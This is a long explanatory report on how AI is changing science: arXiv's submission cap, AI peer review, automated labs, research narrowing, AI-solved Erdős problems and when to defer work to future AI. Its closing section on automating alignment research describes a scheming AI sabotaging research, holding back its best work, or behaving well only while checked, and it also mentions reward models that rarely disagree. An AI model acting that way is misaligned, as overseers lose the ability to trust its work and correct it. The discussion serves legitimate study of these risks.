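The other main result may matter more to readers. Persuasion explains that among papers written with AI help, more complex writing goes with a lower chance of publication. Complex writing used to go with better papers, so a hurried reviewer could learn something from the prose. A polished introduction now takes almost no effort, and readers who still trust it will pick the wrong papers. Google DeepMind reports a similar problem with grant applications, where an AI agent can tailor the text to the funder's criteria and recent winners. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants.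 Interviews are harder to automate, but they cost more and may favour people with long experience.

### Limiting submissions

Most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists first post their papers on the preprint server arXiv. Volunteer moderators screen submissions for basic suitability but don't review them in depth. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced the cap as a "stopgap" in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explaining that AI had removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers.

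| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

The figure for September 2025 comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300. At the September 2026 rate, each unpaid moderator would have to look at roughly four to nine papers every day. That month's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests.

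Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October's total was 4.4% higher than September's, compared with average growth of about 3.5% a month over the previous year, so the cap did not visibly reduce submissions. But one month is too little to judge the cap by, and the total may be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the cap stops those authors, it could save moderators a lot of work while hardly changing the total. Moderators' hours or the number of rejections would be a better measure.

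The cap is also easy to get round, as telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, pointed out the day after the cap began. It applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, while someone who works alone can't. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to send only their best two. Authors therefore do some of the selecting themselves, and they know their papers best but aren't impartial.

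Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to volunteers' time instead of to how much science people are doing. Someone with agents and laboratory automation may legitimately produce more than two results a month. The complaint is fair, because the limit treats careful and careless authors alike. But unlimited posting would not give readers more time, and it would leave them to do the sorting that moderators could no longer do.

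Other rules try to identify careless authors. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This rule is easy to enforce because a moderator can look up a reference in a minute. But it catches only the most obvious cases, so a paper with a false theorem and real references would pass.

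### AI reviewers

AI can also do some of the checking. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial so far, run at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). People reviewed the papers, and an AI commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague comments, misunderstandings and rude remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. AI can therefore improve human reviews, but in this trial it didn't save reviewers any time.

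The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and gave main-track papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews carried no scores, and people made the decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy. These ratings are an imperfect guide to whether a review caught the real errors, but one would expect AI to do well on technical accuracy.

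Judging whether a paper deserves attention is harder. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) combines a survey with experiments on the reward models used to train AI systems. The flaw described in its title is serious here because a reviewer who likes nearly everything doesn't help readers choose what to read, however good the individual comments are. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that his team wants to find out whether language models can identify the more rigorous papers.

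Google DeepMind recommends starting AI in peer review with objective tasks such as finding errors, and letting reviewers use it openly, since many already use it secretly where it is banned. This seems sensible, because an author or a second reviewer can quickly confirm a reported error but has nothing to check in a low score for importance.

### Automated laboratories

A laboratory that runs itself is the equivalent of an AI reviewer for claims about the world. In October 2026, the company Molecule.one and Google connected a Gemini model to Molecule.one's system, Maria, and an automated laboratory. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, researchers asked for a reaction that removes one nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common fragments by a carbon–carbon bond, which is useful in making drugs.

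The AI systems suggested a reaction within three days. They later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists checked and adjusted the plan. Most of the experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment without the troublesome ingredient worked. The chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient, and 37 of the next 96 experiments produced the compound. By November 1, about a month after the start, the team had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

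A month is impressive for finding and testing a new reaction, although there is no comparison group of chemists working without AI. Planning took only 30 minutes of that month. Being able to run hundreds of small experiments at once helped more, because one lucky success could show the team what had gone wrong.

Such laboratories suit only some questions. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds AI research systems, told Hall that they mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that they can be prohibitively expensive. Governments are paying for more of them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network, and separately gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that is meant to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. When funders choose what to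 automate, they also choose which hypotheses are tested first.

Checking also needs people who can recognise a mistake, as Anna Pertl and her colleague did when they corrected Co-Scientist. According to Infobae, scientists gain this ability through years of failed experiments and mislabelled data, work that AI companies offer to take over. If agents did all of it, they would produce more results, but fewer people would learn to judge them.

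### How a reading filter sets an agenda

If people still can't read everything despite the remedies, they will let AI choose what they read, as some already have to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in RMF24's report that without AI tools, nobody can look through all of each day's new papers to find the valuable ones.

A small bias in such a tool can have a large effect. Take the 200 papers again, 50 of them on unfamiliar topics, and suppose these 50 are as good as the rest. A filter scores every paper and passes the best. Because its developers trained it on past citations, it scores the unfamiliar papers too low by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary).

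| Papers the filter passes each month | Unfamiliar papers among them, without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the same bias removes about a quarter of the unfamiliar papers from the longest list and two-thirds from the shortest. A busy reader who asks for only the four best papers a month would see an unfamiliar one about once every three months, and might conclude that little was happening outside the familiar topics.

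It also matters how many people use the same filter. If 20 researchers each read 20 of the 200 papers, chosen at random, together they miss about 12%. If they all use one filter with the same settings, they all read the same 20 and miss 90%. Whoever chooses those settings then has more influence over what the field builds on than any single editor or reviewer, probably without seeing this as setting an agenda. The same applies when agents rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind asks what a national funder should do if agents propose the top hypotheses for an entire field, along with very expensive plans for testing them.

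Readers can estimate how many good papers a filter misses by sampling the ones it rejects. If a filter passes 20 papers a month and rejects 180, a reader could check ten of the rejected papers at random. Finding one worth reading would suggest that the filter misses about 18 a month, though a sample of ten gives only a rough estimate. A group of researchers could check more papers and get a better estimate, with each reading only one or two.

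## Whether AI narrows or widens what is studied

The main evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026), which compared papers that use AI with papers that don't. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. The best evidence that AI can widen research comes from mathematics, where AI systems have attempted problems that nobody had time for.

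### How AI papers differ from other papers

Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the ones that use AI, they trained BERT, a language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on every title and abstract. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75%. Experts labelled a sample of papers from each science, and BERT's F1 score against their labels was 0.875, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

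To measure breadth, the team used another model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found their average position *c*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They did the same for 1,000 other papers and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

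The study measured engagement with a paper as the share of pairs of its citing papers in which one cites the other. A paper with 10 citations has 45 such pairs. If 9 of them are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%.

| Measure | AI papers or their authors, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
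| Average time before first leading a project | 7.33 years, against 8.70 |
| Knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among the papers that cite a given paper | 22% lower |
| Knowledge extent of a paper together with those that cite it | 3.46% larger |

Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of knowledge in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They also clustered more tightly around certain topics.

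### What the comparison leaves open

The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, though it is often read that way. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year on 90 topics, and then 100 papers that use AI appear on 8 of those topics. If the 100 papers are additional, the field still covers 90 topics. If their authors gave up 10 topics that no one else studied, it covers 80. The AI papers cover 8 topics in both cases, so their narrowness can't show whether the field has lost any.

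The 4.63% figure is also a difference in distance, not the share of topics that have disappeared. Part of the difference could come from vocabulary, because the positions depend on titles and abstracts. AI papers share phrases such as "neural network", which may place them closer together even when their subjects are as varied as those of other papers. Papers that use any single method, such as electron microscopy, might look narrow for the same reason.

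The drop in engagement could also have a harmless cause. Researchers who use a protein-prediction tool to study malaria and those who use it to study crops will both cite the tool, but have little reason to cite each other. That would fit the last row of the table, which shows that the work built on an AI paper is slightly broader than usual. Hao and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe "lonely crowds" of papers that share popular topics but seldom cite each other.

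Selection affects the productivity figures most. In the analysis of careers, an adopter is anyone who has published an AI paper. If the output figures are based on the same definition, prolific scientists will be over-represented among adopters even if AI doesn't raise their output. For example, if 1% of all papers used AI at random, someone with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of being an adopter, and someone with 5 papers a 5% chance. The advantage persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, so selection is less likely to explain all of it, but the team accepts that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

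Most of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which long predate chatbots, and the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. The data end in March 2025, so they include about two years of work since ChatGPT and almost nothing by agents that choose their own experiments. A scientist who asked a chatbot for a research topic and then did ordinary laboratory work would count as a non-user. The results from 2023 onwards resemble the earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

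Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of applying it, and the social sciences and humanities. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) included these fields in *When AI Meets Science*, which covered 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. They used a language model to extract the methods from each abstract and decide whether any of them was AI. They too found that AI papers concentrated on fewer topics than other papers did, so the narrowness is unlikely to come just from Hao's distance measure or choice of sciences. But their study also compares AI papers with other papers, so it has the same selection problem.

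Castro-Torres and colleagues also checked how often abstracts mention the AI methods used in a paper. In about 350,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI methods in 7.6% when they searched the full text and in 2.1% when they searched only the abstract. The full-text search probably produced some false positives. Still, both studies seem to compare papers that mention AI in their abstracts with a group that includes many papers that used AI but didn't mention it there.

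### Why AI might pull research together

Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for where scientists adopt AI. They found that adoption was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, its earlier impact or its priority for funders. Machine learning needs many examples, so scientists use it where data are plentiful. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce, benefit less.

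Bisht and colleagues describe the same tendency as a case of the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara. An institution that makes this mistake first measures what is easy to measure, then disregards what it can't measure, presumes those things are unimportant, and finally treats them as if they didn't exist. AI systems need a number to optimise, so projects that use them tend to favour questions with a convenient number. In the search for a solid electrolyte, that number is usually conductivity.

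They add that AI in science is mostly "technology-push", meaning that researchers start with a capable tool and look for problems that suit it. Under "demand-pull", researchers would start with a need and build a tool for it. The distinction is useful, but their large-scale evidence that research has narrowed comes from Hao's study, so the two papers are not independent evidence of narrowing.

If AI papers attract more citations and their authors lead projects sooner, these rewards could further draw ambitious scientists to topics where AI works. Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI papers are cited more, but they found higher retraction rates outside some of the physical sciences and engineering, so the extra citations are not a reliable sign of better work.

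Scientists' own preferences may narrow the choice of questions further when AI suggests ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that an idea's similarity to a scientist's own work was the strongest single predictor of whether the scientist would adopt it, even after controlling for their rating of its quality. Novelty mattered much less than how probable the idea seemed. A recommender could therefore offer a wide range of questions and still mostly speed up work that people were already inclined to do.

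### Whether different models have different ideas

If one model has a narrow range of ideas, a laboratory could consult several. In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, Bisht and colleagues tested how much this helps. They used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers: 50 from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

Each model did two tasks. In the first, it was given a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them, a task with a more or less right answer. In the second, it was given the whole paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it. Every model did each task 10 times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total.

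The team measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. They also calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of ten, which is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.

| New hypotheses | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
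| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one added less than one distinct idea. On the first task, where the models were supposed to agree, answers from different companies' models had a similarity of 0.77 for the materials papers and 0.81 for the biology papers, so the open-ended task produced more variety, but not much more.

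The experiment lacks a human comparison. If ten scientists read the same paper and each had to name one next step, their proposals might also overlap heavily, especially since the instructions asked for a hypothesis based on a gap the paper identified. The models answered without knowing what the others had proposed, whereas a laboratory can ask for ten different ideas. The similarity score mostly reflects subject matter, so "more lithium raises conductivity" and "more lithium lowers conductivity" could score as nearly the same idea.

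Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Other researchers have shown that this training reduces variety. The hivemind experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because it didn't compare models before and after preference training. Shared training data could produce the same result.

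### Five effects of a question recommender

Convergence matters more if scientists act on what the models propose. Khosrowi analyses this through performativity, the power of a prediction to change the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will run short of cash can be self-fulfilling, because customers hear it and withdraw their money, whereas a forecast of many infections can be self-undermining, because people stay at home. A forecast of next year's research topics could have either effect, since some scientists will join a predicted topic and others will avoid it because they expect competition.

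Khosrowi sorts the possible effects by comparing what scientists would pursue with and without the recommender.

| Effect | Pursued without the recommender? | Pursued with it? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes, but sooner | Either |
| Expansion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection | No | Yes | No |
| Foreclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention | Yes | No | No |

Sourati and Evans look for "alien" hypotheses in an attempt to widen what is studied. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, could misdirect research. According to Bisht and colleagues, two materials scientists judged that the overwhelming majority of its proposals failed on novelty, practical use or whether anyone could make them. A laboratory that worked through such a list would spend months on materials nobody needs.

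Expansion and misdirection both widen what scientists study, while foreclosure and prevention both narrow it. Measures of breadth like Hao's can't show whether a change is good, because a field gets narrower whether it stops pursuing bad ideas or good ones.

### When accurate predictions stop being evidence

Developers usually test recommenders on papers that scientists wrote without seeing the predictions, so a good score shows that the system has learned something about what scientists do. Khosrowi argues that once scientists read the predictions, accuracy also reflects the system's influence on them.

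Suppose scientists will take up 20 of 100 possible topics next year. If nobody sees their lists, a skilled forecaster who names ten topics gets six right, and someone who picks ten at random gets two right. Now suppose the lists are public and scientists take up half of the listed topics they would otherwise have ignored. The forecaster then gets 6 + 2 = 8 right, and the person picking at random gets 2 + 4 = 6.

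| Correct predictions out of ten | Nobody sees the list | Scientists follow half of the rest | A funder pays for everything on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecaster | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Random list | 2 | 6 | 10 |

A random list of predicted topics that scientists half follow scores as well as a skilled list that nobody sees. If a funder funded every listed topic, both lists would score perfectly. If scientists avoid the listed topics, a good list will look inaccurate. The scores also don't measure whether the topics were worth studying.

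### A trial that could tell the effects apart

Khosrowi suggests that evaluating recommenders may take sophisticated experiments, since nobody can observe what the same scientists would have done without one. A randomised trial could supply the comparison. For example, with 400 research groups:

1. Each group lists five questions it plans to pursue.
2. The recommender suggests five other questions to each group.
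3. A random half of the groups see their suggestions. The organisers seal the rest.
4. After three years, experts judge which of the planned and suggested questions were worth pursuing, without knowing which groups saw suggestions.

Each half of the trial then has 1,000 planned questions and 1,000 suggested ones. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Questions pursued | Suggestions sealed | Suggestions seen | Effect |
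|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, worthwhile | 300 | 270 | Foreclosure of 30 |
| Planned, not worthwhile | 150 | 100 | Prevention of 50 |
| Suggested, worthwhile | 20 | 60 | Expansion of 40 |
| Suggested, not worthwhile | 10 | 40 | Misdirection of 30 |

The two halves pursue almost the same number of questions, 480 and 470, so judging by the number of projects alone, the recommender would seem to have done very little. The number of worthwhile questions rises only from 320 to 330, because 40 are gained and 30 are lost. Acceleration would appear separately, as a shorter time to answer questions that groups pursue with or without the recommender.

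A third set of groups could receive plausible questions picked at random. If they changed their plans as much as the groups given the recommender's questions, and did as well, the benefit would come from having a list at all, not from how the recommender chose the questions.

The hardest part is judging the questions that groups dropped, since they have no results and experts are poor at predicting success from a proposal. The organisers could pay other teams to study a random sample of these questions. Groups also affect each other, because a rival may pick up a question that one group drops. Assigning whole subfields to each half of the trial would reduce this problem but require many subfields. Most groups already ask AI systems for advice, so the trial would measure what a recommender adds to the tools they have.

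### Problems that nobody had time for

AI could widen what is studied because people have to ignore most open questions, including easy ones, while a machine can try hundreds in a week. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes evidence from particular research settings that AI can redirect attention to less-explored areas.

Mathematics is a good test case because the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős posed thousands of them in papers and letters, and many were forgotten. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

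In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
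| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing what Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of these, seemingly new | 5 |

The other eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. Mathematicians had answered one in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". None of the five new solutions deserved a paper by itself, and the right expert could easily have found any of them. But no expert had, which supports the argument that AI widens what is studied, because the problems had stayed open for lack of attention.

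The agent saved people attention at one stage but required more of it at another, where they had to reject 137 flawed answers and 50 that were correct only under a wrong reading of the problem. The slowest step was checking whether each solution was new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the agent found, and some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

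The value of such solutions is modest on average. The mathematician Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and that solving one need not have wider implications. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, but they call the solution of three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. Their benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that Bloom picked as the most interesting and difficult still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five models solved 3% of them.

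Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician who has worked on the site's problems, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians used to study one problem at a time but can now "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". This would let them ask a new kind of question, such as which techniques work on which sorts of problem. But in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao pointed out that "successes are announced and failures are not", so a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed.

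By September, Tao was worried that good open problems were being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush of AI attempts to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising directions secret. In Khosrowi's terms, this would be foreclosure, because colleagues would never hear of questions they might have pursued.

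So far, AI has widened the group of people who work on Erdős problems, though it has driven away at least one expert. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of the problems, told Quanta Magazine that there is no longer any point in trying. But Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support, has become one of the site's most active contributors, and many of the new results in early 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models.

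The widening also has limits. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models better than other areas. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, highly concentrated in certain fields. The obscure problems got attention only because Bloom had put them on a list. Biologists could make a similar list of neglected genes, but each attempt to study one would need a laboratory.

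### Which findings conflict

Hao's result is compatible with the Erdős results because they measure different things. Hao's study excludes mathematics and measures how far apart papers are in topic, regardless of what anyone had studied before. By that measure, thirteen forgotten problems in combinatorics would count as a narrow set because they are close in topic, even though nobody else was working on them. AI could easily help people answer more neglected questions within a few well-suited fields while drawing effort away from other fields. Both results could come from people using AI where it works best, which is on data-rich topics in the natural sciences and in areas of mathematics such as number theory and combinatorics.

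The two results on AI papers in Hao's own study are also compatible. AI papers cover fewer topics, but researchers on a slightly wider range of topics build on them. One would expect both results from a tool that people develop on a few standard problems and then use elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues have a low opinion of their solutions, while Bloom praises the later ones. Their assessments differ mainly because the models improved between December 2025, when Aletheia ran, and the following May, when OpenAI announced its unit distance result.

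Researchers disagree about whether AI reduces the total range of questions that scientists study. Hao and colleagues say that AI adoption shrinks it, whereas *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed and the net effect on creativity ambiguous in theory. The second position is better supported for now. To show shrinkage, researchers would have to measure all the papers in a field, including those that didn't use AI, and find that breadth fell more where adoption was faster.

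People also disagree about what happens after the neglected problems are solved. Tao expects good problems to become scarce, while optimists expect easier answers to lead to new questions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counted 717 problems that AI has been used on and found that mathematicians had posed 36 of them in 2026 itself, so people are still adding to the supply. But that is only 5%, and a count of problems AI has already been used on can't show how many good ones are left.

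## Which questions to work on now and which to leave for later AI

When research tools keep improving, a group has to decide when to work on each question as well as how much effort to give it. Some questions become much easier if the group waits. For example, someone who spent 2024 on one of the more obscure Erdős problems could have left it for the AI system Aletheia, which attempted 700 of them in December 2025. Other questions lose most of their value if nobody starts on them early.

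### When waiting finishes a project sooner

In 1999, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. That year Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, showed in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* that a group with a fixed budget and a big enough calculation could finish sooner by waiting a while and then buying a faster computer. They evidently wrote the paper as a bit of a joke, but the arithmetic is right.

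Suppose a project would take *L* months with today's tools, and tools double in speed every *d* months. If the group waits *w* months before starting, it finishes after

*T*(*w*) = *w* + *L*/2^(*w*/*d*)

months. The table shows a 60-month project with tools that double in speed every 12 months.

| Months of waiting | Months of work | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 months |
| 6 | 42.4 | 48.4 months |
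| 12 | 30 | 42 months |
| 21.5 | 17.3 | 38.8 months |
| 36 | 7.5 | 43.5 months |
| 58 | 2.1 | 60.1 months |

At this rate, each month of waiting shortens the project by almost 6%. Waiting a month saves more than a month if the project would take longer than *d*/ln 2, or 17.3 months, where *d* is the doubling time. The group should therefore wait until the project has shrunk to that length, and start immediately if it would already take less. With an 18-month doubling time, the threshold is 26 months.

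The calculation assumes that a project keeps the speed it started with, as it does if a group buys one computer and runs one program. Researchers who rent AI models can switch to a better one halfway through. If they always use the latest tools, the 60-month project takes about 26 months when they start today, and waiting can only delay the result. But waiting saves effort. If they start after 21.5 months, they finish in month 33.5 but work for only 12 months instead of 26. They must decide whether getting the answer about seven and a half months earlier is worth 14 more months of work.

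The formula also applies the same speedup to every part of a project. Suppose that 24 of the 60 months are an experiment that no software can shorten, and the other 36 are analysis. Delaying the whole project then saves at most six months. But if the group starts the experiment today and buys its computer when the data are ready, the analysis takes 9 months instead of 36, and the project takes 33 months in total. Clinical trials and ageing tests on batteries are therefore worth starting now, even if most of the analysis should wait.

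Tools may not keep improving at the same rate. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. Here is what happens to a group that expects a 12-month doubling time and waits 21.5 months:

| Tools actually double in speed every | Finished after waiting 21.5 months | Finished after the best possible wait |
|---|---|---|
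| 6 months | 26.5 months | 25.4 months |
| 12 months | 38.8 months | 38.8 months |
| 24 months | 53.7 months | 53.7 months |
| Never | 81.5 months | 60 months |

Leaving a question for later AI still works if a group badly misjudges how fast AI will improve, but not if AI stops improving. The group can limit the lost time by checking every few months whether its tools have improved, and starting work on the question if they haven't.

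### Work that loses value if it waits

The waiting calculation assumes that an answer is equally useful whenever it arrives and that the group already knows which question to ask. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) drops both assumptions in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival, but most of his reasoning applies to other research.

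Ord's main reason for delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see which research will help with it. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another approach mattered more, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

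Work that redirects a field, trains people or recruits more of them is worth doing early, because everything done afterwards benefits. Ord suggests that such work could be worth ten times as much now as later. Some research also has to start early because it has many stages that can't overlap, though Ord is least sure how much this matters. His factors of ten are guesses, and he assumes that the main danger is 25 to 35 years away. If it is only a year away, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will help is a much weaker reason to delay.

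MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, ask which problems people can leave to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. (In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds it up further.) They think waiting often makes sense. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until that AI arrives. But people can't defer a problem that arrives before the AI that could solve it, or one they can only act on before then.

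Their examples of closing opportunities are mostly political. They expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last important treaty has lasted almost 60 years. The United States and China might also agree in advance to share the gains from superintelligence, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. A country that had already built it would have no reason to sign. Research on how to write either agreement is much less useful after the opportunity has passed, even if AI could then do it perfectly in an afternoon.

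MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that work today can make AI useful sooner. Collecting good data and defining questions precisely would let AI start on a problem earlier, and they think gaining even a few months could be valuable. So people may have good reason to work on a question now even if they expect AI to answer it.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people can align or control superintelligence. If people can't, leaving questions for it would be a mistake whatever the schedule.

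Learning to judge research also takes years of hands-on work, which better AI may not shorten. A laboratory might therefore give students some experiments that an agent could run faster. It would get fewer results this year but would later have people who can spot a bad result. Reliable measurements are also worth making now, because nobody can check predictions for 500 new electrolytes against old data that omit the temperature or pressure.

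### Research on whether to trust AI

Alignment research is the hardest kind to leave for later AI, because the AI that would do the work is also what the research is about. Researchers can't just ask that AI whether it is trustworthy and accept the answer.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), nevertheless thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and human researchers are slow and few. If AI speeds up research on AI capabilities while people still do all the safety research, safety research will probably fall behind.

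Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would count as one, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. People could then use it to help with the rest of the alignment problem.

The plan could fail because people can't tell good alignment research from bad. It could also fail because the AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and sabotages the research or holds back its best work. Or people might not give the project enough time, staff and compute. The first problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others.

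| Kind of research, in Carlsmith's terms | How people judge it | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Making a model cheat less often on coding tests |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on harder ones |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Deciding whether today's evidence applies to far more capable AI |

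Carlsmith would first automate the research that people can test, and then use a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which they can still check. The result would help them decide whether to trust the model on difficulty 3, which they can't check. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people spot the ones they had missed. The physics test would not work on a scheming model that behaved well only while people could check its answers.

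Carlsmith accepts that people may start too soon and waste time on work that a slightly better model would do far more efficiently, but he doesn't propose a split between starting now and waiting. The waiting calculation helps a little, since it implies that researchers who can upgrade their tools waste some effort by starting early but don't finish any later than if they had waited. When the deadline is the arrival of a dangerous system, finishing on time matters more than saving effort.

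Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could go badly wrong even without any scheming. They worry about the final judgement that a new model is safe, which combines many pieces of evidence. Suppose four tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four miss it only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. If all four rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could fail together as often as 20% of the time, or 125 times as often. A judgement that wrongly assumed independence could therefore be far too confident even if every test report were accurate.

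Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of a model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Developers also train models on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover one only after releasing a dangerous system.

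Bowkis and colleagues consider choosing what to study one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to judge whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. In their sketch of a late stage of automation, people still make these judgments, in a role like a research funder's. That is a reason to keep some human researchers working in the field, though they won't necessarily choose well, since human funders also struggle to predict which projects will succeed.

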